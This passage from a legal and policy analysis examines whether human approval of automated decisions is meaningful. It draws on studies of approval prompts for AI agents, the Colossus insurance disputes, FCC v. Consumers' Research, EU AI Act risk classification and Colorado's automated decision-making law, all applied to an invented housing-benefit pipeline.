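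Members of the third group could settle matters calmly beforehand, but 148 of the 245 excessive actions they faced (about 60%) still went through. The 35 members set four rules each, chose "ask" for 114 of the 140, and then mostly said yes when asked. A person had approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went through. The group's blocking rate was 20.1 percentage points lower than that of the people who reviewed every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points lower than the automatic reviewer's.

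These figures also imply that the people asked to approve every action let through roughly 40% of the excessive ones. They did better than the automatic reviewer by less than six points, which could easily be chance. The approval prompts described each action without recommending it, so deference to advice can't be the whole explanation. Some participants may have been happy with an action they had not requested. Even so, the experiment casts doubt on relying on an approval prompt as the main safeguard.

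Developers report similar habits, although they know the technology far better. Among the 107 practitioners whom Salerno and colleagues surveyed about permission requests, 47.7% said they read them carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee described reading nothing when they had three hours to deliver something. The paper also cites a 93% approval rate for permission prompts among users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Like the caseworker's 1%, that figure is hard to interpret, because most of the requests may have deserved approval. Salerno and colleagues warn designers not to treat repeated approval as a stable preference, since it may reflect fatigue or a deadline.

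Almost all of these practitioners (98.1%) were more willing to grant read-only access, which would include the housing agent's searches.

Carefully reviewing an agent's code doesn't seem to make developers much more careful about approving its actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers about seven types of agent action, such as running destructive commands or reading secret files. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference that was not statistically significant. Developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents were more likely to do this than those who did not (70% against 43%). This association remained after the researchers adjusted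 for how often and how long people had used agents, so it doesn't seem to arise only because heavy users hear of more incidents and approve more requests.

All of this is self-reported, and "at least one type of action" is a low threshold. Developers who inspected diffs, which list exactly what has changed, were less likely to approve four of the riskier types of action without proper checks, perhaps because a diff gives the approver something definite to check. A list of the documents in the file, with those missing from the summary marked, might help a caseworker in the same way. Only 20% of the developers logged or audited their agents' actions, so most would struggle to produce the record that the fourth test requires.

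### Colossus and the insurance adjusters

Some statutes now set standards for human involvement, including the EU AI Act and a Colorado law that defines meaningful human review. Older American disputes show two different ways of judging an approval step.

In the late 1990s and early 2000s, many insurers adopted Colossus, a program that valued bodily injury claims. It applied fixed variables and weights to the details of a claim and recommended a settlement. Insurers described it as advisory because adjusters could depart from its figure. The trial lawyer Rick Wagner writes in *AI-Assisted Decision-Making and Emerging Tort Liability* (Colorado Lawyer, 2026) that litigation and regulatory investigations revealed that the recommendation often anchored the settlement even where an adjuster nominally reviewed it. The central issues were how insurers had built the program into their work and whether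 adjusters kept any meaningful discretion in practice. State regulators' investigation of the insurer Allstate's use of Colossus ended in a multistate settlement.

Wagner distinguishes assistance from substitution. A tool assists if the person understands its limits, can question its conclusions and can override them. It substitutes for the person if its output effectively settles the result, which usually happens because of workload and performance targets rather than a written policy. In Wagner's hypothetical example, a health insurer's staff have high caseloads and must record their reasons whenever they disregard a software warning. The housing office's 15-minute explanation works the same way. Requiring reasons for overturns but not for approvals makes approval the easy choice, even though it looks like good record-keeping.

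The article gives no figures for how often adjusters departed from Colossus, and a settlement with regulators is not a court's finding about what happened. The article makes the fairly conventional legal point that an organisation that selects a tool, configures it and builds it into daily work remains responsible for the foreseeable harm, whatever the tool is called.

### Who set the contribution factor

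The Supreme Court case *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025) concerned authority rather than practice. American telecommunications companies must pay into a fund that subsidises service for rural areas, people on low incomes, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. Each quarter, the Federal Communications Commission sets the "contribution factor", the fund's projected expenses divided by the companies' projected revenues. For the first quarter of 2022 it was 25.2%, so a company expecting $10 million in covered revenue owed $2.52 million. A private non-profit corporation, the Administrator, prepares both projections.

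Consumers' Research, a non-profit group, argued that the Administrator was in effect setting a tax. A federal appeals court agreed that the scheme was unconstitutional, by nine votes to seven according to National Review's *En Banc Fifth Circuit Strikes Down FCC's Universal-Service Tax as Unconstitutional Delegation*. The majority opinion, by Judge Oldham (2024), held that Congress had handed power to the Commission, which had handed some of it on to the Administrator, and that the two transfers together broke the Constitution even if neither did so alone.

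The Supreme Court reversed this by six votes to three. Justice Elena Kagan found that the Administrator advised the Commission, which made the decisions. For revenue, the Administrator was "just doing arithmetic" with the companies' own figures. Estimating expenses took more effort, but the Commission's rules fixed who qualified for subsidies and how to calculate them. The Administrator had to refer any unclear rule to the Commission. The Commission could revise the projections before it published the factor and for 14 days afterwards.

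The challengers also complained that the Commission approved the projections almost automatically. Kagan replied that it was enough that the projections could not take effect without the Commission's approval, "regardless of how freely given", and that how often the Commission revised them was not the legal question. She added that a ratio of approvals to rejections may be hard to interpret, because a high one could mean that the Commission was paying no attention, that the two bodies had settled their differences informally beforehand, or that the task was so narrow that there was little to dispute.

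Justice Neil Gorsuch's dissent, which Justices Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito joined, did not argue that the approval was a sham. Gorsuch would have struck down the scheme because Congress had given the Commission a power to tax without setting a rate or a real limit, and therefore saw no need to decide whether the Commission had given too much to the Administrator. The dissent did observe that most of the Administrator's directors represented groups with a financial interest in a larger fund, and it listed constitutional questions about the arrangement that the parties had not raised. So the disagreement about who decided was mainly between the appeals court and the Supreme Court's majority. (Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, who joined the majority, doubted that the Constitution contains a separate rule against delegating to private bodies at all.)

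Kagan's point about ratios is right, and it is the same point as the arithmetic of the 1%. The Supreme Court could leave the ambiguity unresolved because it was asking who held the power to decide. By that standard the caseworker decides every application, since no refusal goes out without the caseworker's approval. An office that wants to know whether anyone has exercised judgement over a particular applicant also has to ask the question raised in the Colossus disputes. Planted errors and blind decisions are ways to answer it.

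The Administrator's duty to refer unclear rules upwards is worth copying whichever question one asks. If the recommender had to return a file and state the unresolved point, such as whether to count the latest month's pay or the average, the caseworker would receive a question instead of a finished answer to approve.

The office could instead spend its 250 hours reading 750 files in full, all from applicants with irregular incomes, whose results depend most on the summariser's choice. No one would then individually approve the decisions for the other 9,250 applicants, which the law may not permit, at least for refusals. If the law does require individual approval, the office needs quick signatures for legal authority as well as full readings for judgement, and should set aside separate time for each.

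## Risk classification under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 regulation, sets strict requirements for "high-risk" AI systems on matters such as data, documentation, accuracy and human oversight. A system that helps a public authority decide who gets housing benefit is normally high-risk. Article 6(3) makes an exception for systems that perform only certain limited tasks, some of which, such as detecting duplicates, sound like a clerk's ministerial work.

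The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May 2026, explains the exception most fully. Even the final guidelines will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Consultation on the draft closed on 23 July, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). Secure Privacy (2026), a vendor of compliance software, reports that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026. None appears to have come out by early December, so the details may still change.

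### Intended purpose and listed uses

The Act covers software only if it is an AI system, which Article 3(1) defines as a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". The universal credit calculator and the Robodebt averaging formula probably don't meet that definition, since both carried out arithmetic that people had specified in full. If so, the Act would not have covered either of them, however much harm they did.

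If the software is an AI system, its classification depends on its intended purpose, which is the use that the provider, usually the developer, describes in the instructions, sales materials, public statements and technical documentation. If a provider presents a system as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission treats those uses as intended. For example, a line in the terms of service that rules out benefit decisions isn't enough if the provider's sales examples include them.

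The housing-benefit office might build its pipeline from a general language model. Under Article 25(1), an organisation that changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk takes on the provider's duties. The office would then write the prompts, state the purpose and classify the result itself.

The intended purpose has to match a use listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including employment, education and migration. Point 5(a) lists AI systems that public authorities, or others acting for them, use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential public benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits. The European Commission names housing benefits as an example. A system that evaluates eligibility falls under this point even if it plays no part in the final decision. Evaluating eligibility includes working out how much someone should receive.

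The list is exhaustive, so a tool may be used in processing benefit applications and still fall outside it. For example, a system that only recommends which caseworker should handle an application doesn't evaluate eligibility, so its provider needs no exemption.

### The four exemptions

A system with a listed use can still avoid the high-risk label if it meets one of four conditions in Article 6(3). The European Commission wants providers to read the conditions narrowly, because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. It gives examples on both sides of each line:

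| Condition | Example that can qualify | Example that does not |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Labelling evidence "useful" or "less useful" |
| (b) Improving finished human work | Clarifying the language of a completed promotion report | Replacing a person's plan with a substantially different one |
| (c) Detecting patterns in past decisions | Looking for inconsistencies in completed eligibility checks | Proposing outcomes in live cases |
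| (d) Preparatory task | Giving a caseworker references to the relevant law | Recommending that an application succeed or fail |

Under condition (a), sorting school applications by grade qualifies because the applicant has already stated the grade on the form. The system copies that fact into a category and doesn't assess whether the child is suitable. Labelling evidence "useful" doesn't qualify, and neither does scoring or ranking, because the system has to make a value judgement rather than copy a stated fact. The label also affects what happens next, since a caseworker will probably read the evidence marked "less useful" last, if at all.

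The Commission applies this distinction to visa files. A system may convert scans into text, put documents into fixed folders such as "identity documents", and mark exact duplicates. It may not hide documents, rank them by merit, suggest next steps or assess anyone's credibility. The distinction resembles the legal one between ministerial and discretionary acts, although the Commission doesn't use those terms.

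In another example, the Commission accepts that flagging incomplete forms for return to the applicant could be a narrow procedural task. That description fits a system that checks for empty boxes, but not one that has to judge whether the evidence is sufficient, and the example doesn't distinguish between the two.

Condition (b) requires a person to have finished the work and reached a result. The system can then refine or check that result, but must not materially change it or alter anyone's legal or economic position. In the promotion example, managers choose the ratings and write the justifications before a writing assistant improves the language and flags wording that may be biased. The housing office could use the same exemption for a model that simplifies the wording of a finished decision letter.

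Condition (c) allows a system more influence, because a person may change a decision after reading its output. The standard example is a tool that detects anomalies in a teacher's grading. The human assessment must already be complete, the system may only compare it with earlier decisions, and nobody may change the result without "proper" human review. The European Commission takes this to mean a meaningful and comprehensive review that also considers what the first official took into account. The system must therefore explain a discrepancy as well as flag it.

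Condition (d) covers tasks done before the assessment, such as indexing and searching. Recital 53, in the Act's explanatory preamble, says that the output's possible impact on the later assessment must be "very low". The Commission looks mainly at the task's role and how close it is to the final human decision. A tool that lists provisions and guidance for a caseworker supplies general information and may qualify. A chatbot that answers legal questions about a particular person's application is high-risk, because its answers materially influence the decision.

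However, a component's closeness to the decision is a poor guide to its influence on the outcome. The duplicate detector runs near the start of the housing pipeline, but it can still decide the case by deleting one payslip. The US Supreme Court rejected a similar shortcut for officials in *Gaubert*.

### The bar on profiling

A system with a listed use is always high-risk if it profiles people, even if it meets one of the four conditions. The Act uses the definition of profiling from EU data-protection law, which is automated processing of personal data to evaluate personal aspects of someone, such as their economic situation, health or reliability. The European Commission explains that the evaluation must involve some prediction, assessment or judgement, so sorting people by age, sex or height is not necessarily profiling.

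The exemption is unavailable no matter whom the system profiles. In one example, a recruitment tool looks for departures from a company's earlier hiring decisions, which might satisfy condition (c). But it also evaluates the personal characteristics of the recruiters who conduct the interviews, so the exemption doesn't apply. The housing office would also lose the exemption if a tool for finding inconsistent decisions profiled its caseworkers.

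The office's recommender very probably profiles applicants, since it evaluates their economic situation. A summariser probably doesn't if it only repeats facts from the file, but describing an applicant as "unreliable about reporting income" probably is profiling. An instruction to "give the relevant facts" might not reliably prevent such descriptions, so a provider who relies on an exemption should forbid them and test for them.

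### Documentation and registration

The provider decides whether its own system qualifies for an exemption. Before the system goes on the market or into service, the provider must register it in an EU database and write down its intended purpose, the listed use that would make it high-risk, the exemption condition it meets and why, and why it doesn't profile anyone. The high-risk duties then don't apply to the provider or to the organisations that use the system.

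Market surveillance authorities can ask for the assessment, evaluate the system themselves and order corrections. They can also penalise a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules. The European Commission encourages organisations to check the database before they buy an AI system.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, keeps the four conditions and the duty to register. Its recitals describe registration as crucial for public accountability, but the regulation shortens the required entry by deleting point 7, a short summary of the grounds for the exemption, and point 9, a list of the countries where the system was available.

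The provider must still state in the database which condition it relies on. A tenants' group could learn that a company considers its summariser to perform a preparatory task, but not why. Authorities can still obtain the full assessment. Even so, cutting the summary of reasons was a mistake, because a provider could have written it in a few minutes and it was the part outsiders could most easily have challenged.

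### Split architectures and agents

Under paragraph 75 of the draft guidelines, providers should assess a split architecture as a whole. Otherwise, a provider could avoid the rules by dividing a high-risk system into small parts and claiming an exemption for each. Several AI systems count as one if they form part of a larger system and their combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence an individual decision. If the larger system influences key aspects of the decision, its parts lose their exemptions.

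Paragraph 76 preserves the exemption for some procedural and preparatory functions linked to a high-risk system, on two conditions. The function must be genuinely separable, and it must not "structure or feed outputs that materially influence the examination of an individual case". Selling a component separately isn't enough. A text extractor that supplies figures for a benefit decision does not meet the second condition, regardless of who makes the extractor. The same extractor could qualify if the office used it only to build a searchable archive of closed cases.

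If applied strictly, this would leave few systems exempt under condition (d), since preparatory work nearly always feeds the assessment it prepares for. The Commission's examples suggest a way to reconcile this with the condition. In them, the exempt translation and summarisation tools pass their output to a caseworker who makes the decision. A summariser might therefore be exempt when a caseworker reads its summary alongside the file, but not when it passes the same summary to a recommender.

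The draft treats agents less consistently. Paragraph 75 applies the combined assessment to agentic systems if their linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose. Paragraph 90 repeats the rule for split systems and adds that a component also loses its exemption if it is "part of complex interconnected systems, such as agentic AI systems". That alternative doesn't mention a high-risk purpose or any influence on a decision. Paragraph 90 then refers to paragraph 72, which is about natural persons, although the agent rule is in paragraph 75.

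Suppose the housing office has an agent that only translates applications, choosing its own dictionaries and text-recognition tools as it does so. The European Commission accepts translation as a procedural and preparatory task. Under paragraph 75, the agent could arguably keep the exemption for such tasks, because its linked actions produce only a translation. But under the wording of paragraph 90, it would lose the exemption merely because its parts belong to an agentic system.

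Paragraph 75 is probably the better guide to what the Commission meant, since paragraph 90 refers back to an earlier explanation and Article 6(3) contains no special rule for agents. The broader version has some merit, though, because a provider can't list in advance every step an agent will take, and an agent that translates today may decide tomorrow that a document isn't worth translating. Until the final guidelines settle the point, a cautious provider would assume that the exemption doesn't cover agents.

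### Classifying the housing-benefit pipeline

Suppose the housing-benefit office is in an EU country. If somebody assessed each component separately, the results would probably be as follows:

| Component | Classification on its own | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Text extractor | Exempt under (a) | It turns unstructured data into structured data |
| Duplicate detector | Exempt under (a) only for exact duplicates that it marks and doesn't remove | Other cases require judgement or hide evidence |
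| Summariser | Exempt under (a) and (d) only if the caseworker reviews the source | The summary must not replace the file |
| Rule retriever | Probably exempt under (d) | It finds provisions but doesn't apply them |
| Income calculator | Probably outside the Act | It is ordinary code with a fixed rule |
| Recommender | High-risk | It evaluates eligibility and proposes a result |
| Caseworker | Outside the Act | A person is not an AI system |

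A component's name is not enough to classify it. Recital 53 lists detecting duplicates as a narrow procedural task, but in the visa example, a system may only mark exact duplicates and may not hide documents. The office's duplicate detector removes records and has to judge near-duplicates, so a provider who relied only on the words "detect duplicates" would misclassify it.

The nearest example to the summariser is a system that condenses medical reports for officials who decide on healthcare benefits. The European Commission exempts it because it only summarises, and because the official must review the relevant information in the reports before deciding. The second reason would not apply to the office's summariser, because the caseworker almost never opens the original documents.

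The rule retriever falls between a tool that lists relevant law, which is exempt, and a chatbot that answers legal questions about a case, which is high-risk. It returns only provisions, but it chooses the five "most relevant" ones for a particular applicant. If it leaves out the provision on changes of income, the recommendation and the caseworker's decision may both fail to account for it. The retriever would have a much stronger case for exemption if it returned every provision on a topic in a fixed order.

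If the office replaced the calculator's code with a language model, the calculator would become an AI system. Comparing someone's income with the threshold is part of evaluating eligibility, and the result would be hard to describe as preparatory because it can settle the case.

Assessed together, the components form a high-risk system because their combined purpose is to evaluate applications for housing benefit and the recommender's output materially influences each decision. The text extractor, the detector, the summariser and the retriever all contribute to that output, so none of them can keep a separate exemption. The calculator's code is probably part of the system too.

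The two methods differ most for the text extractor, which is the clearest exemption when assessed on its own but falls under the high-risk rules when assessed as part of the pipeline. This result is sensible because, although the extractor makes almost no choices, misreading £1,142 as £1,442 would move an applicant from below the £1,200 threshold to above it.

The office might try to change the classification by removing the recommender. The caseworker would then see a summary, five provisions and an income figure, with no proposed result. The office could claim that each remaining AI component is preparatory, but the test in paragraph 75 is whether their joint outputs materially influence the decision. They almost certainly do if they point to only one answer and the caseworker never opens the file. Joint replay would provide evidence of whether they influence it.

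### Why human approval does not exempt a system

The European Commission gives human involvement no weight in deciding whether a system has a listed high-risk use, because adding a caseworker who approves every result doesn't change what the system is for. Article 14 also requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so if oversight were enough for an exemption, a provider could avoid the high-risk rules by complying with one of them.

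A person's role can matter later, when the provider has to show that the system's task is procedural, preparatory or limited to improving finished work. In another of the Commission's examples, a system transcribes and summarises a conversation between a caseworker and an applicant. It can be exempt because the caseworker was present and can check the summary, unlike the housing office's caseworker, who knows only what the screen shows.

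The examples leave a practical gap. A vendor could instruct caseworkers to review the original file and, on that basis, classify its summariser as exempt. An office could then buy the tool and give caseworkers 90 seconds per application. Since intended purpose includes the conditions of use, the office has arguably changed the purpose and become responsible as the provider. But nobody would discover this from the vendor's assessment, and a busy office has little reason to check.

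### Purpose and role instead of measured effect

The Act classifies a system by what the provider intends it to do and what part it plays in the process. It doesn't directly consider whether a component has a choice or whether that choice changes an important outcome. The two approaches often give the same result, as when a system labels evidence "useful", but they can differ. For example, a recommender that applies a completely fixed rule has no latitude but is high-risk because it evaluates eligibility. A summariser may have plenty of latitude and still qualify for an exemption.

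The best argument for the Act's method is that a provider needs to know a system's classification before selling it. A flip rate depends on the other components and on how the customer's staff work. The same summariser might change no outcomes in an office where caseworkers read every file, and change 1.8% of them in the invented office. If classification depended on the flip rate, a product could be exempt for one customer and high-risk for the next, or change category when a customer hired more staff. Purpose and role are more stable, and an authority can examine them without rerunning thousands of cases.

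A provider could also manipulate a test based on measured effect by choosing easy files or substituting summaries that hardly differ from the originals.

The first objection to the exemption is that providers classify their own systems. A provider saves money if its system is exempt, and it writes the description on which the exemption depends. The registration entry no longer includes the provider's reasons for claiming the exemption. Authorities can investigate, but they need some reason to suspect a product registered as a minor tool.

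The summariser is the best example of what self-assessment can miss, because its choices change outcomes most often for applicants with irregular incomes. In Rickman's study, Google's Gemma left out more of women's health problems than men's when summarising care notes, which resemble the medical reports in the Commission's example of an exempt system. An official reviewing one report at a time would be unlikely to notice such a pattern.

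The draft is ambiguous about whether a provider could ignore such findings. It says that once a system meets a condition, its risk is not assessed separately, but the same paragraph says that providers must interpret the conditions in light of the principle that an exempt system does not materially influence the outcome. Recital 53 describes such a system as one that has no impact on the substance, and thereby the outcome, of a decision. Evidence that a summariser regularly changes results should therefore count against the claim that it meets the condition.

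A reasonable compromise would keep the classification by purpose and role, but expect providers to test any exempt component that selects or condenses evidence. Providers could replay old cases in a typical setup and include the results in the assessment, which must already explain why a condition applies. If guidance proved too weak, the European Commission could modify the conditions in Article 6(3) through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. The Commission must also review the list of high-risk uses every year.

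### When the rules apply

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed the high-risk rules, mainly because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline with updates to October 2026, notes that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first relevant standard, on quality management, came out only in October 2026. The main dates are now:

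| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | The Act's general rules |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for uses listed in Annex III, including the four exemptions |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems that providers intend for public authorities |

The start date of the registration duty is less clear. The European Parliament and Council postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the chapter on high-risk systems, but the duty is in Article 49, which is in Section 5. Read literally, Article 49 has applied since 2 August 2026. But the duty concerns providers who have concluded that Article 6(3) exempts their system, and Article 6(3) doesn't apply until December 2027. The duty therefore probably has little practical effect before then.

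From the same date, certain organisations must assess how a high-risk system listed in Annex III would affect fundamental rights before they start using it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission is taking comments on a template for this assessment until 15 January 2027. A public office that decides on housing benefit would very likely need to complete an assessment.

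If the housing office puts its pipeline into service in January 2028, it must comply immediately. If it starts in November 2027, it has until August 2030, but a significant change to the design would end this grace period early. It isn't clear whether a new prompt for the summariser would count as a significant change, which could discourage the office from tightening an instruction it knows is too loose.

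## Other laws that turn on influence or on discretion

The EU AI Act classifies a system mainly by its purpose and role. Some other laws apply according to how much an output influences a particular decision, and others according to whether the decision involves discretion. A law about influence tends to restrict an income calculator with a fixed rule, because its output settles many cases. A law about discretion tends to let the same calculator run unattended, because applying the rule involves no discretion.

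### Colorado's definition of material influence

Colorado's governor signed a law on automated decision-making technology on 14 May 2026, according to the Colorado Department of Law's *Statement of Basis, Specific Statutory Authority, and Purpose* (2026). The law replaces a 2024 act that never took effect, and applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* defines the technology broadly, as anything that processes personal data and computes an output that someone uses to "make, guide, or assist" a decision about an individual. The main duties apply only if the technology materially influences a consequential decision in one of seven areas, which include housing, lending and public benefits. Material influence has two parts, and both must be present:

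1. The output is a "non-de minimis" factor in the decision, meaning more than a trivial one.
2. The output affects the outcome, for instance by ranking, scoring, recommending, constraining or "otherwise meaningfully altering how a consequential decision is made".

A flip rate is direct evidence on the second part. The summariser in the housing-benefit office clearly affects outcomes, since it changed about 180 of them a year. But a flip rate of zero might not be enough for an operator to rule out the second part, because the final words of the definition cover how someone makes the decision as well as the outcome.

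The act excludes "incidental, trivial, or clerical uses" from material influence. An operator could argue that copying an income from a payslip is clerical even when a misreading makes someone lose their benefit. "Clerical" should probably be read in light of the two words beside it, which both describe small effects. But the act doesn't define "clerical", and Missouri's judges used the same word for ministerial acts.

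The act also applies only to people "doing business in Colorado", and doesn't specify whether that includes public agencies. For this comparison, suppose a company runs the housing-benefit pipeline in Colorado on the office's behalf.

### Two exclusions for summaries

Two clauses of the act exclude summarising, on different terms:

| | First clause | Second clause |
|---|---|---|
| What it excludes | The tool, from the definition of the technology | The action, from the definition of a consequential decision |
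| Who or what summarises | A tool "used by an individual" | Any covered type of technology |
| Purpose | Solely to summarise, organise, translate, draft, route or present information "for human review of administrative processing" | To summarise, organise or present information for human review |
| Limit on influence | None | The system must not produce a score, recommendation or other inference that materially influences the outcome |

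The act doesn't apply to a tool that satisfies the first clause, however strongly its summary influences the reader. A tool that relies on the second clause loses the exclusion once an inference it produces matters to the result.

If the first clause covered every tool that summarises for a human reader, the second would be almost redundant, and courts generally avoid such readings. One way to reconcile the two is to limit the first to tools that a person chooses to use on a particular file, and apply the second to summaries inside a larger automated system. The first clause's odd reference to "administrative processing" may narrow it further, to checks on paperwork.

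The invented summariser doesn't satisfy the first clause on this reading. The pipeline runs the summariser on every application without anyone asking, and the summary goes to the recommender as well as the caseworker, so the summariser doesn't work solely for human review.

The second clause is harder to apply because it refers to what "the system" produces. If the system is the whole pipeline, the recommender's proposals rule out the exclusion. If it is the summariser alone, the exclusion depends on whether a summary contains an inference. Draft rules from August 2026 would define "other inference" as any "opinion, characterization, or non-objective conclusion". Describing an applicant as "unreliable about reporting income" would meet that definition. A summary that leaves out the employer's letter may contain no inference, even though such omissions are what change outcomes in the invented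 office.

If the company replaced the recommender with a button marked "summarise" for the caseworker, the tool would probably satisfy the first clause, even if the model, the prompt and the omissions all stayed the same. The legislature could close this serious gap by adding the second clause's limit on influence to the first clause and stating that the limit covers omissions.

A third exclusion, for "narrow procedural tasks", resembles the EU's condition in Article 6(3) but explicitly requires that the task neither generate a prediction or inference about the person nor materially influence the decision. A tool described as a duplicate detector could therefore fall outside the exclusion if it deletes a genuine payslip and that deletion materially influences the decision.

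### The attorney general's draft rules

Colorado's attorney general must adopt rules on disclosures and consumer rights by 1 January 2027, and may clarify what "materially influence" means. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two standards for when a factor is too small to count. Under Standard 1, a factor is too small only if its impact was "trifling, trivial, or incidental", and it isn't enough that other factors mattered more. Under Standard 2, a factor is too small if it wasn't a substantial factor, which may be the case when independent factors played a "significantly larger role".

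The two standards can give different results in close cases. Suppose a caseworker reads a full file for 20 minutes and can't decide whether to count some irregular income. The recommender proposes a refusal, and that persuades the caseworker to refuse. The proposal counts under Standard 1 but might not under Standard 2, which compares the sizes of the contributions, because the file contributed much more to the caseworker's thinking. Yet without the proposal, the applicant might have received the money.

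Both standards come with the same presumption. An output that sets a threshold, restricts the options or produces a recommendation or similar result counts as materially influential if it meets three conditions:

- It concerns the person whose case it is.
- The decision-maker reviewed it, or somebody used it to screen the data that the decision-maker saw.
- It is consistent with the outcome.

The deployer, the organisation that uses the technology, can rebut the presumption. Under Standard 1, good evidence would be a judgement that the decision-maker recorded before seeing the output. Under Standard 2, the deployer could show that someone with authority and knowledge of the subject independently reviewed substantial other information that supported the outcome. The recorded judgement is more convincing evidence because the output can't have influenced it.

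The department revised the draft on 6 October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, Crenshaw (2026) reports that the revision adopts Standard 2 and keeps the presumption. Crenshaw objects that the presumption confuses correlation with causation, because it applies even when a trained reviewer reaches the same conclusion as the tool on independent grounds. In the invented office, the caseworker accepts 99% of proposals, so the presumption could apply to 9,900 applications a year even if the caseworker had read every file.

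Crenshaw is right that agreement doesn't prove influence, but a presumption only determines who has to produce the evidence. Here the company holds all of it, including the screen logs and records of the time spent on each file, so the applicant can't show what the caseworker read.

The Chamber also wants the department to confirm that the law doesn't cover tools with preset thresholds or "if-then" rules, since they "exercise no discretion of their own". That would add a test of discretion to a law about influence. But the August version of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) includes an example in which the department treats such a tool as covered. An organisation gives grants towards the costs of buying a home. The tool finds that an applicant's income exceeds the $75,000 limit, an employee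 reviews the result, and the organisation refuses the grant. Because the tool is covered, the applicant must receive an explanation.

The Chamber's best argument is that a person applying the same limit would also have refused, so the software adds nothing. This holds only if the income figure is correct, and an applicant who receives no explanation is unlikely to discover that it isn't. (The act does exclude "calculators" by name, without defining them. They appear in a list with spell-checking and web hosting, which suggests general-purpose tools, so an income calculator built for benefit decisions probably can't rely on the word.)

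SIFMA (2026), which represents the securities industry, asked the department to recognise that automatically sorting cases for human review doesn't materially influence a decision. EPIC, a privacy organisation, and two other consumer groups argued that deployers could use parts of the draft to evade responsibility. The public hearing took place on 26 October, and the department doesn't appear to have issued final rules by early December.

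### Review after a refusal

The Colorado act lets anyone who suffers an adverse outcome that the technology materially influenced request "meaningful human review", but it doesn't require a person to approve each decision. The deployer must offer this review as far as is commercially reasonable. The reviewer must have the authority to change the decision, be trained for the work, consider the available relevant primary evidence and not "default to the system output". The reviewer must also have enough information to understand the output's purpose, limitations, inputs and main factors.

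The caseworker's 90-second approvals wouldn't meet this definition, because the caseworker almost never opens the primary evidence. The office may still have time for proper reviews. If it refuses 2,000 applications a year and one in ten refused applicants requests a review, 20-minute reviews would take about 67 hours a year, compared with the 250 hours now spent on approvals.

Requests only help people who know they have something to contest. The August draft would address this by letting them obtain all the personal data behind a decision, including recommendations and the technology's inputs. The summary is one of the recommender's inputs, so an applicant could read it and notice that the employer's letter was missing. Crenshaw wants to limit this right to the underlying categories of data, excluding final scores and inferences, because disclosing those could reveal how a company's model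 works. That limit might be reasonable for a fraud score, but a summary of someone's own file reveals little about the model and may be the only place where an omission is visible.

The August draft would also require reviewers to give a written reason whether they approve, modify or override the output, while the invented office requires one only when they overturn a proposal.

Another example in the draft weakens the review. In it, a shop refuses a customer a store credit card, and the customer asks for a review. The reviewer confirms that the technology worked as intended and that the customer's credit score was below the cut-off. No one has to examine the score itself or the underlying evidence, which is hard to reconcile with the statutory duty to consider relevant primary evidence.

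### Duties on the makers of components

Colorado's act also covers companies that supply only part of a system. A "developer" includes anyone who makes a component that they design, market, configure or contract for use in a covered system, even if the component doesn't influence decisions by itself. A vendor that sells a text extractor for benefit pipelines could be a developer. The maker of a general extractor is not a developer if it doesn't actually know that somebody has built its product into such a system.

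From 2027, developers must give deployers several kinds of information:

- the intended uses and the known harmful ones
- the categories of training data, as far as they are known
- the known limitations and risks
- instructions for using and monitoring the technology and for human review
- notice of material updates, which can include changes to default settings

These duties apply only if the developer marketed, configured, sold or licensed the technology to influence consequential decisions. An organisation that builds a pipeline solely for its own use is not a developer under the act, but it still has a deployer's duties.

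The August draft adds a rule for companies in the middle of the supply chain, such as those that build applications on another company's language model. If the technology they combine is covered, they must reasonably obtain the earlier developers' documentation and pass it on. This would help an auditor who needs to list the components and their instructions. But documents for each part won't show how the parts behave together, and "known limitations" include only what somebody has tested. The department asked for comments on whether developers should have to disclose their tests or state that they ran none. Such a requirement would be useful for summarisers, whose vendors could measure latitude before selling the product.

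Only the attorney general can enforce the act against a developer or deployer, usually after giving them 60 days to correct a violation. Applicants can't sue under the act, but they keep their existing rights under other laws.

### When a score is itself the decision

The EU's Court of Justice had already considered an upstream component in its SCHUFA judgment of 7 December 2023 (case C-634/21). A lender refused a loan to an applicant known as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. When OQ asked SCHUFA to explain, it disclosed the score and outlined its method, but withheld the weights as a trade secret. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

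Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data-protection law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. The EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score is itself such a decision if a third party "draws strongly" on the score when it enters into, carries out or ends a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that lenders almost always refused consumer loans to applicants with insufficient scores.

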